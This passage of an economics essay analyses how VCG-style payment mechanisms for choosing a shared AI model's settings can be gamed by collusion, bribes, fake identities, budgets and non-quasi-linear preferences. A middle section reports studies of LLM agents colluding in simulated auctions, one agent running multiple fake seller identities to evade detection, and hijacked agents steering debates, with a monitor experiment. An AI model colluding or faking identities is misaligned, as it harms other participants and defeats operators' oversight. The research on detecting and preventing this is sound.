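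The operator could avoid the problem by treating each coalition as one participant, if it knew who was acting together. But the hospital and the schools would have no reason to disclose their alliance, because they would pay 45 for B as a single participant, compared with 40 if they reported separately and honestly.

Colluders take a risk because they have to guess what everyone else will report. If C were worth 150 to the firms instead of 65, B would still win with the exaggerated reports, by 190 to 170. But the hospital would pay 70 for B, which is worth 40 to it, and the schools would pay 40, though B is worth 30 to them.

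Green and Laffont argue that small coalitions gain little in large populations. They calculate that each member of a coalition of n people should report about n times the members' average value. The gain per person then approaches zero as the population grows, provided the coalition is smaller than the sixth root of the population. For a population of one million, the sixth root is ten people.

This calculation finds only the best modest exaggeration, and a huge one can work much better. Suppose a million people have independent values with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their total will almost always lie between −4,000 and 4,000. If two supporters each report 10,000, the project is almost certain to go ahead, and they pay nothing because either report would have been enough. Their main risk is that two opponents do the same. The four reports would then roughly cancel out,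 and each member of the winning pair would pay about 10,000. Green and Laffont's reassurance therefore holds only if something keeps reports within reasonable limits.

*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) considers pairs in which one participant pays the other to lie. The hospital could pay the firms 10 to report 30 for C instead of 65. B would still win and the firms would still owe the operator nothing, but the hospital's bill would fall from 35 to 0. Alternatively, the firms could pay the schools 20 to report 100 for C instead of 20. C would win and nobody would owe the operator anything. The schools would end up with 40 instead of 25, and the firms with 45 instead of 20. The hospital would get nothing.

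Preventing every such bribe leaves the operator with almost no choice of rules. Schummer proves that if the list of outcomes is finite and values can change gradually, preventing bribes requires that no one's report affect how well off anyone else is. If preferences can also vary widely enough, the outcome and the payments must be the same whatever people report. In the hospital example, the firms lose nothing by lowering their report for C, so anyone who benefits from a lower report can get one with a small bribe.

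Schummer assumes that the partners know each other's values, trust each other and can transfer money. The result still holds even if most of each bribe is lost in the transfer.

### Back to voting

In *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) require protection only against coalitions that can hold together without side payments, meaning that no member or smaller group within the coalition can gain by breaking the agreement.

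In their example, ten people decide whether to fund a project that costs 4 per person and is worth 0, 3 or 10 to each of them. If seven people value it at 3 and three value it at 10, their total value of 51 exceeds the total cost of 40. Under VCG the project goes ahead and everyone pays 4, so the seven lose 1 each. If all seven report 0 instead, the project doesn't go ahead and nobody pays.

Coalitions can also avoid charges without changing the decision. Suppose three people value the project at 10, three at 3 and four at 0. The total is 39, so the project doesn't go ahead, but VCG charges each of the four people who value it at 0 a payment of 3 for stopping it. If everyone reports 0, the decision is the same and nobody pays.

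Bierbrauer and Hellwig look for mechanisms that treat everyone alike, prevent both problems and keep individuals honest whatever they believe about each other. They prove that any such mechanism must be a vote. It must base the decision on how many people would gain from it and charge everyone the same amount, which can depend only on the decision.

A vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel, which the payments were meant to reveal. If three people value the project at 10, it is worth its cost when at least four of the other seven value it at 3. But at a price of 4, people who value it at 3 vote against it, just like people who value it at 0. The operator could get those who value it at 3 to vote for it by charging everyone 1.1 if the project doesn't go ahead, but would then collect unneeded money whenever the vote failed.

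Voting is also vulnerable to fake identities, because anyone who can vote often enough can win. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, works out which rules never reward people for casting extra votes or for staying away, if extra votes are free and the rule treats all voters and alternatives alike. Such a rule may pick an alternative at random some of the time. The rest of the time, it must draw two alternatives at random and choose the one that every voter prefers, or toss a coin between them if the voters disagree.

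In the shared-assistant example, the stakeholders disagree about every pair of settings, so each setting would win a third of the time, as if nobody had reported anything. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that even if 100 people prefer one of two alternatives and one person prefers the other, each alternative wins half the time.

### Whether colluders can trust each other

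Neither the hospital nor the schools gain by breaking their agreement. If the schools add 50 to B as promised, the hospital gets B free whether or not it exaggerates too. The hospital's exaggeration only reduces the schools' payment from 5 to 0. Even a slight interest in staying on good terms could therefore be enough for both to keep the agreement.

The firms' bribe is less secure. If they pay the schools 20 in advance to support C, the schools do better by keeping the money and reporting honestly, since B leaves them with 25 and C leaves them with 20. If payment comes later, the firms have a reason not to pay. Publishing everyone's reports would help stakeholders check their bills, but it would also help the firms check that the schools had supported C.

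Partners may not know each other's values either. Suppose the hospital offers the firms 10 to report 30 for C. If C is worth 30 to them, they can pretend that it is worth 65 and take the money for a report they would have sent anyway. Schummer describes a 1996 result by the economist Jacques Crémer that, for choices between two outcomes, there are Groves mechanisms under which no pair can profit from a side agreement that also keeps the partners honest with each other. Groups of three can always find a profitable agreement, but two of the three can then manipulate it again.

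Collusion is easier to enforce when decisions are repeated. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) analyses *quadratic funding*, a method for supporting public projects. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a central fund makes up the difference. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) considers two people who each have a budget of c and give half to their own project and half to the other's. Each project receives 2c, so each person gains c. If one person keeps the half meant for the other's project, that person gains 1.5c and the partner loses 0.5c. Cheating is therefore more profitable in a single round, but mutual support can be an equilibrium when the rounds continue indefinitely. Stakeholders would have a similar opportunity to sustain collusion if an operator reviewed an assistant's settings every year.

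Someone who controls all the identities in a scheme doesn't have to trust anyone, so fake identities can be more stable than any coalition.

### Evidence from blockchains and AI agents

The most relevant evidence comes from systems that don't use VCG but also depend on each report coming from a different person or agent. Under the quadratic funding formula, a project receives $100 from one $100 contribution, but $10,000 if the same money is split equally among 100 accounts.

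*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) uses past votes to estimate the cost of taking over several blockchain organisations whose members vote with tokens. Splitting tokens among many wallets gains an attacker nothing when each token carries one vote, but it would save money under quadratic voting, in which each wallet's voting power grows with the square root of the tokens it holds. The average cost of matching the honest voters under quadratic voting would be $6,600 at ENS and $74,900 at Uniswap, which is 1,472 and 4,039 times less, respectively, than with one vote per token. These figures assume that nobody else responds to the attack.

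Fake reviewers may already outnumber real ones in some systems for AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain standard that lets agents earn public reputations from reviews. The study flagged 73.5 per cent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BSC and 90.6 per cent on Base as fake, based on shared sources of funding. After the researchers removed the suspect reviews, 77.9 per cent of the affected agents on BSC and 86.8 per cent on Base had no valid reviews left. These figures are estimates, because accounts with different owners can share a source of funds.

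A language model can also run several identities. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a single agent posts fraudulent listings under different seller names and words each one differently, so an operator that looked only for copied text could miss them.

Agents that act for different parties can collude as well. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, as buyers and sellers in a simulated market. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit led to earlier and stronger collusion. A stakeholder who tells an agent to get the best possible deal might therefore unintentionally encourage it to collude.

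Collusion does less damage in some VCG auctions than in a shared decision. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) analyses colluders who understate what items are worth to them to pay less. They don't win more items than they would by reporting honestly, and the total value falls substantially only if the coalition is large. In a shared decision, colluders can overstate their values and impose their choice on everyone else, as the firms can when they bribe the schools.

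### Checking who is behind each report

An operator with three stakeholders can easily check that each one exists, but two of them could be real companies under the same control. To detect this, the operator would need to know who owns each participant and who gives it instructions.

Checking thousands of labelers is more expensive, but the operator may not need to check them all. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method in which the operator first collects the reports, then looks for sets of reports that one participant could profitably have submitted. The operator asks for proof of identity for at least two names in each set, removes any name for which it receives no proof, and repeats the process. If the firms registered twice, they could prove only one identity. The remaining report of 100 would still win them C, but they would have to pay the full price of 50, so they would do better to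 report honestly.

Other checks limit the number of fake accounts but don't eliminate them. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), the quadratic funding platform Gitcoin asked users to submit social media accounts and pay tokens. Websites often use puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs, but these are unsuitable if stakeholders are allowed to report through AI agents.

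Identity checks also don't help if an attacker takes over someone else's agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment by Cui and Du in which an attacker controlled a minority of the agents in a debate and used their confident arguments to pull the rest towards a chosen conclusion. Every agent in such a debate could belong to a real, verified participant.

Even one fake participant can be enough to change the result if it can disappear without paying. Suppose the firms report honestly but also register a fake participant who reports 100 for C. C wins, the firms pay nothing and the fake participant owes 5. An auctioneer can withhold an item from a bidder who doesn't pay, but the operator can't withhold a shared setting from a fake participant. The operator should therefore collect the money before deploying the setting, and recalculate the result if anyone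 fails to pay.

### Fees and caps

A fee for each registration would have to be at least 45 to protect the shared assistant, because a second identity raises the firms' gain from 20 to 65. But honest reporting makes the hospital and the schools only 5 better off than staying silent, and the firms no better off at all, so any fee above 5 would drive all three away.

Small fees can deter fake identities in large votes. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) studies voting rules when each extra vote has a cost. In one such rule, a tie gives each of two alternatives a 50 per cent chance, and each vote by which one leads adds one percentage point to its chance until it is certain to win. An extra vote is then worth at most 1 per cent of the difference in value to the voter between the two alternatives. For the firms, C is worth $45,000 more than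 B, so a cost of $450 per identity would deter them. In a large population, most leads exceed 50 votes, so the majority's choice usually wins.

Caps on reports are of limited use in small groups because they also restrict honest opposition. Suppose nobody may report more than 20 for any setting. If the hospital and the schools reduce any higher values to 20, their combined reports are 30 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C. Two fake firms that each report 20 for C still win and pay nothing.

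In a large population, capping each person's report stops a few people from overwhelming everyone else. In the earlier example with a million people, a cap of 10 would let two colluders shift the total by only 20, but a thousand fake accounts could shift it by 10,000. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes the same weakness in a shared knowledge base for AI agents. New identities have little influence there, but an attacker can create thousands at almost no cost.

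### Detection and selection

Monitoring can work if the operator sees the colluders' messages. *Colosseum* (2026) instructed agents based on GPT-5.4-Mini to collude through a private channel, and compared 40 paired runs with and without a monitor that read the channel and publicly reported any collusion. The monitor reduced a measure of the coalition's advantage from 3.80 to 0.42, though the size of the reduction is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.1). An operator would not see an agreement that a hospital and a group of schools made by telephone.

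An operator can't prove collusion from the reports alone. If B were truly worth 90 to the hospital and 80 to the schools, their honest reports would be identical to the exaggerated ones, and neither group would pay. Punishing similar reports would give honest participants who prefer the same option a reason to misreport.

Where investigators can find other evidence, *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* recommends audits, with penalties much larger than the fraud. If investigators caught one fake identity in ten, the firms' fine would have to exceed 450 to outweigh a gain of 45.

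The operator can also limit who takes part. A short list of known organisations keeps out most fake names, but its members can easily contact one another and each has a lot to gain. For large populations, Green and Laffont mention applying a Groves mechanism to a sample. Colluders who don't know whom the operator will select have to recruit many more people. The operator must draw the sample from a list of verified people, or someone with thousands of fake names could dominate it too. Sampling wouldn't help the hospital, the schools and the firms, because no one else in the group could represent a stakeholder who was left out.

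## When money is worth more in some outcomes than in others

VCG payments keep a participant honest only if a dollar is worth the same to them in every outcome. Suppose a dollar matters half as much to the firms under C as under A or B. This could happen if they normally spend spare cash on extra staff, but under C the assistant does that work. Before payments, A, B and C are still worth 0, 20 and 65 to the firms, and the firms would still pay 10 for A, nothing for B or 50 for C (all in thousands of dollars).

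Paying 50 under C now costs the firms only as much as paying 25 under B, so C leaves them with 65 − 25 = 40, compared with 20 for B. But the operator chooses B if they report 65 for C, so they do better to report more than 70.

No other single report is always best either. When B is free, the firms would pay up to 90 for C, because 65 − 90/2 = 20. When B costs 20, they gain nothing from it and would pay up to 130 for C, which is 110 more than the price of B. The gap they should report between C and B therefore rises from 90 to 110 as B becomes more expensive. The next table shows a case where this matters. The hospital now values B at 90 instead of 40, and A at either 50 or 130.

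| Hospital's value for A | Firms' price for A | Price for B | Price for C | Firms keep under B | Firms keep under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 15 |
| 130 | 0 | 20 | 120 | 0 | 5 |

C costs the firms 100 more than B in both cases, so they get C over B only if they report that C is worth over 100 more to them than B. They want B when the hospital values A at 50 and C when it values A at 130. They would therefore have to know how much the hospital values A to know what to report about B and C.

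The operator's aim also becomes unclear. In the original example, B still has a higher total than C, at 90 against 85. But under C the firms could pay the hospital 40 and the schools 10 to make up for the loss of B, and would have 40 left, compared with 20 under B. This could never happen with quasi-linear utility, because no payments can make everyone better off than under the setting with the highest total.

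### What changes the worth of money

In *Non-quasi-linear Agents in Quasi-linear Mechanisms*, Babaioff, Cole and colleagues (2020) consider quasi-linearity reasonable when the wider economy gives people a constant alternative use for their money. An AI system could change those alternative uses or how much money people have.

A change in wealth causes a problem only when it is combined with something other than money. Suppose a worker would earn 100 under B and 200 under C. If she cares only about her final income, she will pay exactly 100 more for C than for B, whatever B costs. But suppose C also brings workplace surveillance, which she finds as bad as losing three eighths of her final income. If B is free, she will pay up to 40 for C, since 160 with surveillance is as good to her as 100 without it. If B costs 50, she will pay up to 120 for C, or 70 more than for B. If C instead meant losing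 her job, she might have to sell her home to pay a bill that she could easily pay under B.

After a catastrophe, money might buy nothing. If C carries a 10 per cent chance of such an event, a dollar under C is worth 90 cents on average. A charge for choosing C deters people less as the catastrophe becomes more likely, because they miss the money only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. A refund has the same weakness, since it can't compensate anyone after the catastrophe, when they most need it.

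Risk aversion is harmless if it doesn't vary with wealth, but it usually does. Suppose a company cares equally about every doubling of its wealth, and a setting is equally likely to earn it 60 or cost it 40. If the company has 200, it values the setting at about 4. After paying 100, it values the setting at about −2, because it can absorb the loss less easily.

*Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, by Hongyao Ma, Reshef Meir and David Parkes, lists other reasons quasi-linearity can fail, including spending limits, the timing of payments and the use of points instead of money. An operator might hand out points so that rich stakeholders can't outbid poor ones, but leftover points have no fixed value outside the scheme, so utility may not be quasi-linear in points either.

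### Preferences that payments can still handle

Ma and colleagues worked out exactly how far an operator can depart from quasi-linearity. They define a stakeholder's *willingness to pay* for a setting as the payment that would make the stakeholder indifferent between that setting and getting their worst setting for free. For the firms in the example, it is 0 for A, 20 for B and 130 for C.

Preferences are *parallel* if the extra amount that a stakeholder would pay for one setting over another doesn't depend on the price of the other. Let u_B(p) be the firms' utility from getting B at price p, and let g be their willingness to pay for C minus their willingness to pay for B. Their preferences between B and C are parallel if

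u_C(p + g) = u_B(p)

for every price p from zero up to their willingness to pay for B. In the example, the extra amount rises from 90 to 110, so the preferences aren't parallel. If a dollar mattered half as much to the firms in all three settings, they would always pay 90 more for C than for B, and their preferences would be parallel. The worker's preferences are also parallel when she cares only about her final income, even if each extra dollar matters less to her as she gets richer.

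For parallel preferences, Ma and colleagues propose a *generalized weighted VCG mechanism*:

1. Ask the stakeholders for their full preferences over settings and payments, and work out their willingness to pay for each setting.
2. Choose the setting with the highest total willingness to pay. The operator can also use weights and fixed bonuses, as in an affine maximizer.
3. Calculate the Clarke payments as usual, with willingness to pay in place of value.

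Honesty is a dominant strategy because a Clarke price list has no negative prices and at least one free setting. A stakeholder can therefore always do at least as well as getting their worst setting for free. Among outcomes at least that good, parallel preferences guarantee that the stakeholder's best choice is the setting where their willingness to pay minus the price is largest. Preferences over worse outcomes can take any shape, because no stakeholder ever has to choose one. The rest of the proof is the same as for ordinary VCG.

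Ma and colleagues also extend Roberts' theorem, which limits payments to affine maximizers when utility is quasi-linear. Their version covers three or more settings and parallel preferences, where willingness to pay can be any list of non-negative numbers that includes a zero. The operator's rule must be deterministic, be able to produce every setting, make honesty a dominant strategy, never pay anyone, and never leave an honest stakeholder worse off than if they got their worst setting for free. Every such rule chooses the setting that maximises a weighted sum of willingness to pay plus a fixed bonus for that setting. The proof applies the earlier price test to willingness to pay, then follows a known proof of Roberts' theorem. The steps of that proof depend only on differences in willingness to pay between settings, so they still work when everyone's lowest figure is always zero.

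### Why one exception leads to dictatorship

An operator who can't rule out other preferences has far fewer rules to choose from. Suppose that stakeholders may have any quasi-linear preferences, and that for all but one of them the operator must also allow for at least one preference that isn't parallel. Ma and colleagues prove that, with three or more settings, the only rules that meet the conditions above are *fixed-price dictatorships*. One stakeholder chooses from a price list that doesn't depend on anyone's report, and nobody else has any influence, except perhaps in breaking the dictator's ties. The theorem applies even if no stakeholder has a non-parallel preference, because the rule must keep people honest in case someone does.

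The firms' preferences show how the proof works. Suppose the schools are indifferent and the operator gives the hospital and the firms equal weight.

1. The extended Roberts theorem determines the firms' prices from the hospital's report, as long as the hospital's preferences are parallel.
2. If B is the hospital's favourite, the firms can have it free, and they prefer C if it costs less than 90. The choice must therefore switch from C to B when the hospital would pay 90 more for B than for C. For the hospital to accept this switch, B must cost it exactly 90 more than C.
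3. If the hospital would pay 10 more for A than for B, then B costs the firms 10. They now prefer C if it costs up to 100 more than B. By the same reasoning, B must cost the hospital exactly 100 more than C.
4. The hospital's prices can't depend on its own report, so the difference can't be 90 in one case and 100 in the other. The hospital and the firms therefore can't both have a positive weight.

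Repeating this argument for other pairs leaves only one stakeholder with a positive weight. Ma and colleagues then allow one stakeholder after another to have preferences that aren't parallel, and show that the same stakeholder remains the dictator at the same prices.

The theorem still holds if one stakeholder has only parallel preferences, but not if two do. If the operator knew that the hospital and the schools always had parallel preferences, it could run the generalized mechanism for those two and ignore the firms. A rule is Pareto efficient if no other setting and payments could make someone better off without making anyone else or the operator worse off. If the rule must also meet this condition, a single unusual preference of a single stakeholder is enough to force a dictatorship, in which the dictator pays nothing.

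Charging everyone a fixed fee can sometimes avoid dictatorship. If preferences are parallel at all prices above 1, the operator can keep reports honest by adding 1 to every price. However, stakeholders then pay even for their worst setting, which breaks the condition that protects them from loss.

Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa (2026) found a similar result for auctions of several items. They require honesty, efficiency, voluntary participation and no payments to losers. No auction can meet all four requirements if bidders' possible preferences include a sufficiently rich set plus even one preference that has *income effects* and places less and less value on extra items. Income effects mean that a bidder's wealth changes what an extra item is worth to them.

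### Two possible values for a dollar

Ma and colleagues prove another theorem that allows any payments to stakeholders and doesn't protect them from loss. Suppose a dollar can have one of two values to each stakeholder in each setting, say 1 or 0.99, in any combination. If there are at least three settings and stakeholders can value the settings themselves at any amount, every rule that doesn't use chance, makes honesty a dominant strategy and can produce every setting is a fixed-price dictatorship. This holds however close the two values are, even if the operator knows both values but not which one applies to each stakeholder in each setting.

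The proof relies on these stakeholders responding to the general level of prices as well as to the differences between them. For example, the firms prefer B if B is free and C costs 100, but they prefer C if both prices rise by 20.

Suppose the hospital and the firms both have a positive weight, and consider two hospital reports with the same gap between B and C. If these reports led to different price levels for the firms, the firms could have a preference that would produce B after one report and C after the other. The hospital would face the same prices both times, so it would have to be indifferent between B and C. A slight change in the firms' values would break that tie without changing what the firms wanted, and the hospital would then gain by lying.

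The firms' price for C can therefore depend on the hospital's report only through the gap between B and C. By the same argument, it can depend on the report only through the gap between A and C. The hospital can change either gap without changing the other, so the price can't depend on its report at all. The same is true of the other prices, so the hospital has no influence on what the firms pay for one setting over another. This contradicts the hospital's positive weight.

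*Mechanism design without quasilinearity* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2020) also shows that price levels matter. With quasi-linear utility, the operator can add the same amount to all of a stakeholder's prices without affecting honesty, and refund schemes depend on that freedom. The operator loses it when it must allow for a rich enough set of preferences, even if those preferences are arbitrarily close to quasi-linear. Each decision rule that payments can support then has only one payment rule that keeps people honest.

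### How much a lie can gain

These theorems require honesty to be exactly optimal whatever the others report. When preferences depart only slightly from quasi-linearity, a firm may still gain very little by lying. The table shows what the firms could gain by lying in the original example, where B is free and C costs 50.

| Worth of a dollar under C | Firms keep under C | Gain from overstating C |
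|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 17.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 |

If a dollar under C keeps more than 0.9 of its worth, reporting 65 is still best at these prices. More generally, if a dollar loses at most a fraction δ of its worth in any setting, a stakeholder who reports the settings' values before payments could gain at most δ times the price of another setting by lying to obtain it. This is because the honest report already selects the best setting when every dollar keeps its full worth, and the loss in a dollar's worth improves any other setting by at most δ times its price. With δ at 0.05 and a price of 50, a lie could gain at most 2.5.

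The firms also have to predict the prices to gain anything. If they reported a gap of 110 every time, they would end up with 15 instead of 20 when B is free and C costs 100. In large groups, hardly anyone is pivotal and the charges are close to zero, so the possible gain is too, even if δ is large. The risk is greatest when a few organisations face large charges over a decision that could greatly change their finances.

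Babaioff and colleagues study a milder departure, in which each extra dollar paid hurts more than the last but the outcome doesn't affect how much it hurts. Suppose paying p lowers the hospital's utility by p + p²/100. Its bill of 35 for B then lowers its utility by about 47, more than the 40 that B is worth to it, so it would rather report a lower value and get C free. Babaioff and colleagues show that if the operator can use lotteries and participants care about their average spending, each participant can best respond by multiplying all its values by a single factor, which depends on what the others report.

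Babaioff and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which everyone does this, and their model includes shared decisions. They also prove that when bidders value several items separately and buy them in simultaneous second-price auctions, the total willingness to pay for the result in every such equilibrium is at least half of the highest possible total. They don't prove this bound for shared decisions, and their model excludes the firms' case, where the outcome itself changes what a dollar is worth.

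### Decisions that escape the theorems

With only two settings, all preferences are parallel under Ma and colleagues' definition. Suppose the operator removes A and asks each stakeholder the most they would pay for their preferred setting if they could have the other one free. The firms would pay 90 for C, while the hospital would pay 40 for B and the schools 10. C wins by 90 to 50, and the firms pay 50. One of the two settings is always free under Clarke payments, so the firms never have to choose between C and a B that costs 20.

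The operator has to ask that question, though, rather than how much each setting is worth. The firms' values of 20 and 65 differ by only 45, so B would win if the operator used those values. Refunds can also bring the problem back. If the firms received a refund of 10 whichever setting won, they would pay at most 80 for C. If the refund depended on the others' reports, the firms couldn't know which figure to give.

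A longer list of settings is also safe if each stakeholder divides it into acceptable and unacceptable settings and is indifferent within each group. One number then describes what each stakeholder would pay for an acceptable setting. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) applies this idea to bidders who are either satisfied with a bundle of items or not. A generalized VCG mechanism keeps them honest and produces an efficient result, provided they are willing to pay more when they are richer.

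*Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* (2023) describes a different way to avoid this problem, for groups that decide how much tax to collect and how to spend it. Because the tax is part of the decision, people's preferences also show how they value money relative to public spending. Under certain conditions, the operator can use this information to adjust the payments and keep people honest. An operator choosing among A, B and C lacks this information because none of the settings includes a tax.

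### Spending limits

A stakeholder with a fixed budget values money normally up to that limit but can't pay more. If the hospital can spend at most 30, an honest report in the original example leads to B and a bill of 35, which it can't pay. It would have to report a lower value and accept C.

Lowering all its reports to 30 or less wouldn't always be best either. If A costs 10 and B costs 2, the hospital prefers A, which leaves it with 40 instead of 38. To get A, it must report a gap of more than 8 between A and B. But if A costs 35 and B costs 28, it can afford only B, and to get B it must report a gap of less than 7, so no single report is best in both cases.

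Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan (2012), in *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits*, study this problem for sales of identical items, where each bidder has a value per item and a budget. They prove that if bidders keep their budgets private, no auction of two or more items can make honesty a dominant strategy and always produce a Pareto efficient result. The theorem applies to auctions that don't use chance, don't pay out more than they collect and never charge bidders more than their budget or their value for the items they win.

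An auction with all these properties does exist if the auctioneer knows the budgets. In this *clinching auction*, the price per item rises and bidders ask for fewer items. Whenever a bidder's rivals together want fewer items than remain, that bidder buys the difference at the current price. For example, suppose three bidders with budgets of 1, 1.9 and 1 compete for three items. The third bidder values an item at 1, and the other two would pay any price they could afford. When the price passes 0.5, the bidders with budgets of 1 can each afford only one item, so the second bidder buys the leftover item at that price. At a price of 1, the first and second bidders buy one item each.

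With private budgets, a bidder can benefit by delaying a reduction in demand. The delay makes a rival pay more for the next item, which leaves the rival less money to compete for later ones. Without budgets, what a rival paid earlier doesn't affect what they demand later, so delaying doesn't bring this advantage.

Later research has found a few ways around the theorem. In *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009), the auctioneer sells a single good that it can divide into any shares. Bidders never gain by understating their budgets, so the auction only has to deter them from overstating. It can make the bill random, so that anyone who overstates risks a bill they can't pay. But *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) shows that even known budgets aren't enough when bidders may value bundles of different items in any way. A stakeholder's values for several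 settings of an assistant could vary just as freely.

Other researchers have weakened the goal. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) points out that auctioneers seldom want only Pareto efficiency, and that almost all successful designs are variants of the clinching auction. Some researchers instead maximise *liquid welfare*, which counts each bidder's value only up to their budget, and find auctions that come within a constant factor of the best possible total. *Selling to Non-linear Agents* (2020) finds that simple per-unit prices can also come close to the best total when budgets are private. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Shinozaki (2025), in *Strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with hard budget constraints*, keep honesty as a dominant strategy and look for weaker forms of efficiency when bidders have both budgets and income effects. Shinozaki, in *Non-obvious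 manipulability and efficiency in package assignment problems with money*, instead weakens honesty by considering rules that people may be able to manipulate, but not in obvious ways.

An operator with enough money could avoid the problem of budgets by using the expensive version of the Groves payments (h = 0), under which stakeholders owe nothing.

### Which AI decisions come close to quasi-linearity

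The assumption is most plausible when the bills are small compared with what participants own and the decision has little effect on their finances. A choice about the tone of a shared assistant probably meets both conditions for a large hospital. The assumption also nearly holds for decisions that affect companies mainly through their profits, even if the profits are large, because a company that cares only about its final balance has parallel preferences.

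Advertising in a chatbot's replies meets these conditions only in part. An ad in a single reply costs too little to change what a dollar is worth to the advertiser. But Dobzinski and colleagues note that budgets are an important part of bids in Google's and Yahoo's advertising auctions and may be more real to advertisers than their values. An advertiser with a daily budget has to consider what else it could buy with each dollar.

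The assumption is least plausible for decisions about whether to deploy systems that could replace much of a workforce or cause a catastrophe. Collecting payments before deployment doesn't fully solve this, because people who pay in advance still have less money in whatever future follows. Payments would also give people almost no incentive to report honestly if an outcome were certain to make money worthless. Ma and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that everyone would refuse any setting at a high enough price, and Kazumura and colleagues by assuming that some sum of money can compensate for any change of outcome.

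An operator can check for this problem before choosing a mechanism by asking how much more people would pay for C than for B if B were free, and how much more if B cost 20. If the answers differ widely, VCG payments won't reliably get people to report honestly. The operator should ask similar organisations with no stake in the decision, because its own stakeholders might already be trying to influence the result.

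## Whether money can measure what people want from AI

VCG payments can lead people to report honestly what a setting is worth to them in dollars, but that amount also depends on how much money they have. Suppose one person has $1,000,000, another has $20,000, and each would give up 1 per cent of their wealth for the setting they prefer. Their honest reports are $10,000 and $200, so an operator who adds up the reports gives the first person fifty times as much influence. If the richer person wants setting C and forty people like the second want setting B, C wins by $10,000 to $8,000.

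### The case for adding up dollars

Economists can defend this result by noting that the richer person could give each of the forty others $220, more than B is worth to them, and still be $1,200 better off than under B. An operator who chose B would therefore miss a change that, with such payments, everyone would prefer. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging policies by whether the winners could compensate the losers in this way, even if they don't. Supporters of the test add that governments can reduce inequality more cheaply through taxes than by choosing options with a lower total value, and that people who lose out in one decision will gain from others.

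Under VCG, however, the compensation stays hypothetical. The richer person pays $8,000 for C, but the forty others can't receive that money without gaining a reason to exaggerate their losses. The operator of an AI system can't tax anyone and doesn't know whether a government will compensate the people who lose. Wins and losses also won't even out over time if every decision favors the wealthy.

Which setting gets the highest total also depends on who owns the money. If a government divided the wealth of all 41 people equally, each would have about $43,900 and would report about $439. B would then win by roughly $17,600 to $439. An operator can't pick the setting with the highest total and leave fairness to the tax system, because a different setting would have won under a different tax system.

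### Paying for a setting or being paid to give it up

Even for one person with fixed wealth, the operator can price a setting in two ways, by asking how much the person would pay to get it or how much they would accept to give it up. If money were the only thing at stake and the sums were small, the two answers should be close. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) combined studies that had asked both questions about the same good. On average, people demanded 3.28 times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. For environmental goods, the ratio was 6.23.

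A gap of that size could decide the outcome in the shared-assistant example. The hospital and the schools would together pay 50 (in thousands of dollars) to have B instead of C, and the firms would pay 45 to have C instead of B, so B wins. But if C were already in place and the operator asked the firms what they would accept to give it up, they would ask for 148 at the average ratio, and C would stay. If B were in place and the operator asked the hospital and the schools the same question, they would ask for 164, and B would stay. The operator would therefore have to decide who is entitled to what before it could measure their preferences in money.

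Better methods reduce the gap but don't remove it. Tunçel and Hammitt found that it was smaller when people had experience valuing the good and when the study gave them a reason to answer honestly. It was larger for public goods than for ordinary private ones. A shared AI system resembles a public good, and few people have ever bought or sold a change in its behaviour. Operators should therefore probably expect a large gap.

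Dividing everyone's answer by a standard ratio wouldn't help much either. Dean, Ortoleva and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, asked a representative sample of 3,000 US adults how much they would pay for a lottery and how much they would accept to give one up, with real incentives. The two answers were slightly negatively correlated. So the people who appear to care most under one question may not be the people who appear to care most under the other.

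### When the number ignores the amount

Adding up values also assumes that people report higher values for larger benefits. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, reviews such findings and concludes that people often report how important a cause seems to them and ignore the quantity. Their answers also depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the cost of providing the benefit.

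VCG can't correct this, because people who answer this way aren't lying. If an operator asked the public to value a setting that prevented 2,000 privacy breaches and another that prevented 200,000, it might get nearly the same total for both. It would then choose between them based on some minor difference, such as tone. An organisation with accountants is less likely to make this mistake about its own costs.

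### Values that people won't trade for money

Some people refuse to name a price. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) use the title term for values that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones. They suggest that these values express absolute rules about actions, so breaking a rule once seems about as wrong as breaking it many times. Lim and Baron note that when a survey asks people what they would accept for the loss of a public good, many refuse every sum.

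Several uses of AI provoke this reaction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking people whether they agree with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The researchers worded the statements to capture objections that don't depend on how well the weapons work.

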